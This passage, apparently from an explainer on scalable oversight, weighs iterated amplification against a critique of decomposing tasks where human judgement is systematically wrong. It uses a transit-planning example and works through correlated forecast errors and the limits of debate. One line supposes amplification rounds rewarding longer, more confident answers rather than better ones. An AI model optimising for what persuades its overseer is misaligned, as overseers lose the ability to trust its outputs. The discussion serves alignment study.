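Christiano and colleagues defend iterated amplification's assumption that copies of a system can do better together than one copy alone by comparing them with a team of people. Organisations often do things that no member could do alone, despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies trained only to answer the question in front of them should have fewer of these problems. They can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. The team doesn't have to be efficient either. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the system can learn from them, and ten copies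 of the improved system may then do better again. Ten such rounds would multiply performance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

This is a good argument that splitting a task doesn't have to work very well to be useful. But each round has to actually improve the answer. If H prefers the team's answer only because it is longer and more confident, ten rounds will make the answers even longer and more confident, not better.

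Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the assumption is doubtful for the tasks where people most need it. The group includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate. They distinguish tasks that are only hard to define from tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Recognising a bus in a photograph is hard to define but easy to judge. What an experiment implies about a future AI system is much harder to judge, and they think experts will often get it wrong in the same direction.

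Splitting up such a task leaves some parts that still need this kind of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues accept this as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and say that nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research. In the transit question, construction costs are probably easier to judge than the whole. It is less clear whether the same is true of how much weight a city should give to faster journeys compared with access for villages, since that is what divided the residents in the first place.

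Even correct judgements of the parts can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new transport network will fail only if its forecasts of passenger numbers, tax revenue and available drivers are all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if all three forecasts rely on the same population estimate and are always wrong together, the chance is one in ten. Someone who correctly judged each forecast but assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

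Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good answer to this problem. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one bad step is enough to reject it, whereas a forecast depends on the relationships between uncertain pieces of evidence. In principle, H could ask another subquestion about which forecasts share an assumption. That would help with a population estimate that appears in all three reports, but not with an assumption that everyone makes and nobody has written down.

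Science has often recovered from shared mistakes by testing ideas against the world. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that there may be no safe chance to learn this way from misjudging an AI system. A city can survive a bad tram line, but it would have only a few to learn from in a century.

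The alternative is to train on related tasks that people can score and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train a system to predict how transport networks from the 1980s turned out, then ask it to advise on one for 2060. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task. The system might have learned what makes a network succeed, or only what made one succeed when petrol was cheap and most people worked in offices.
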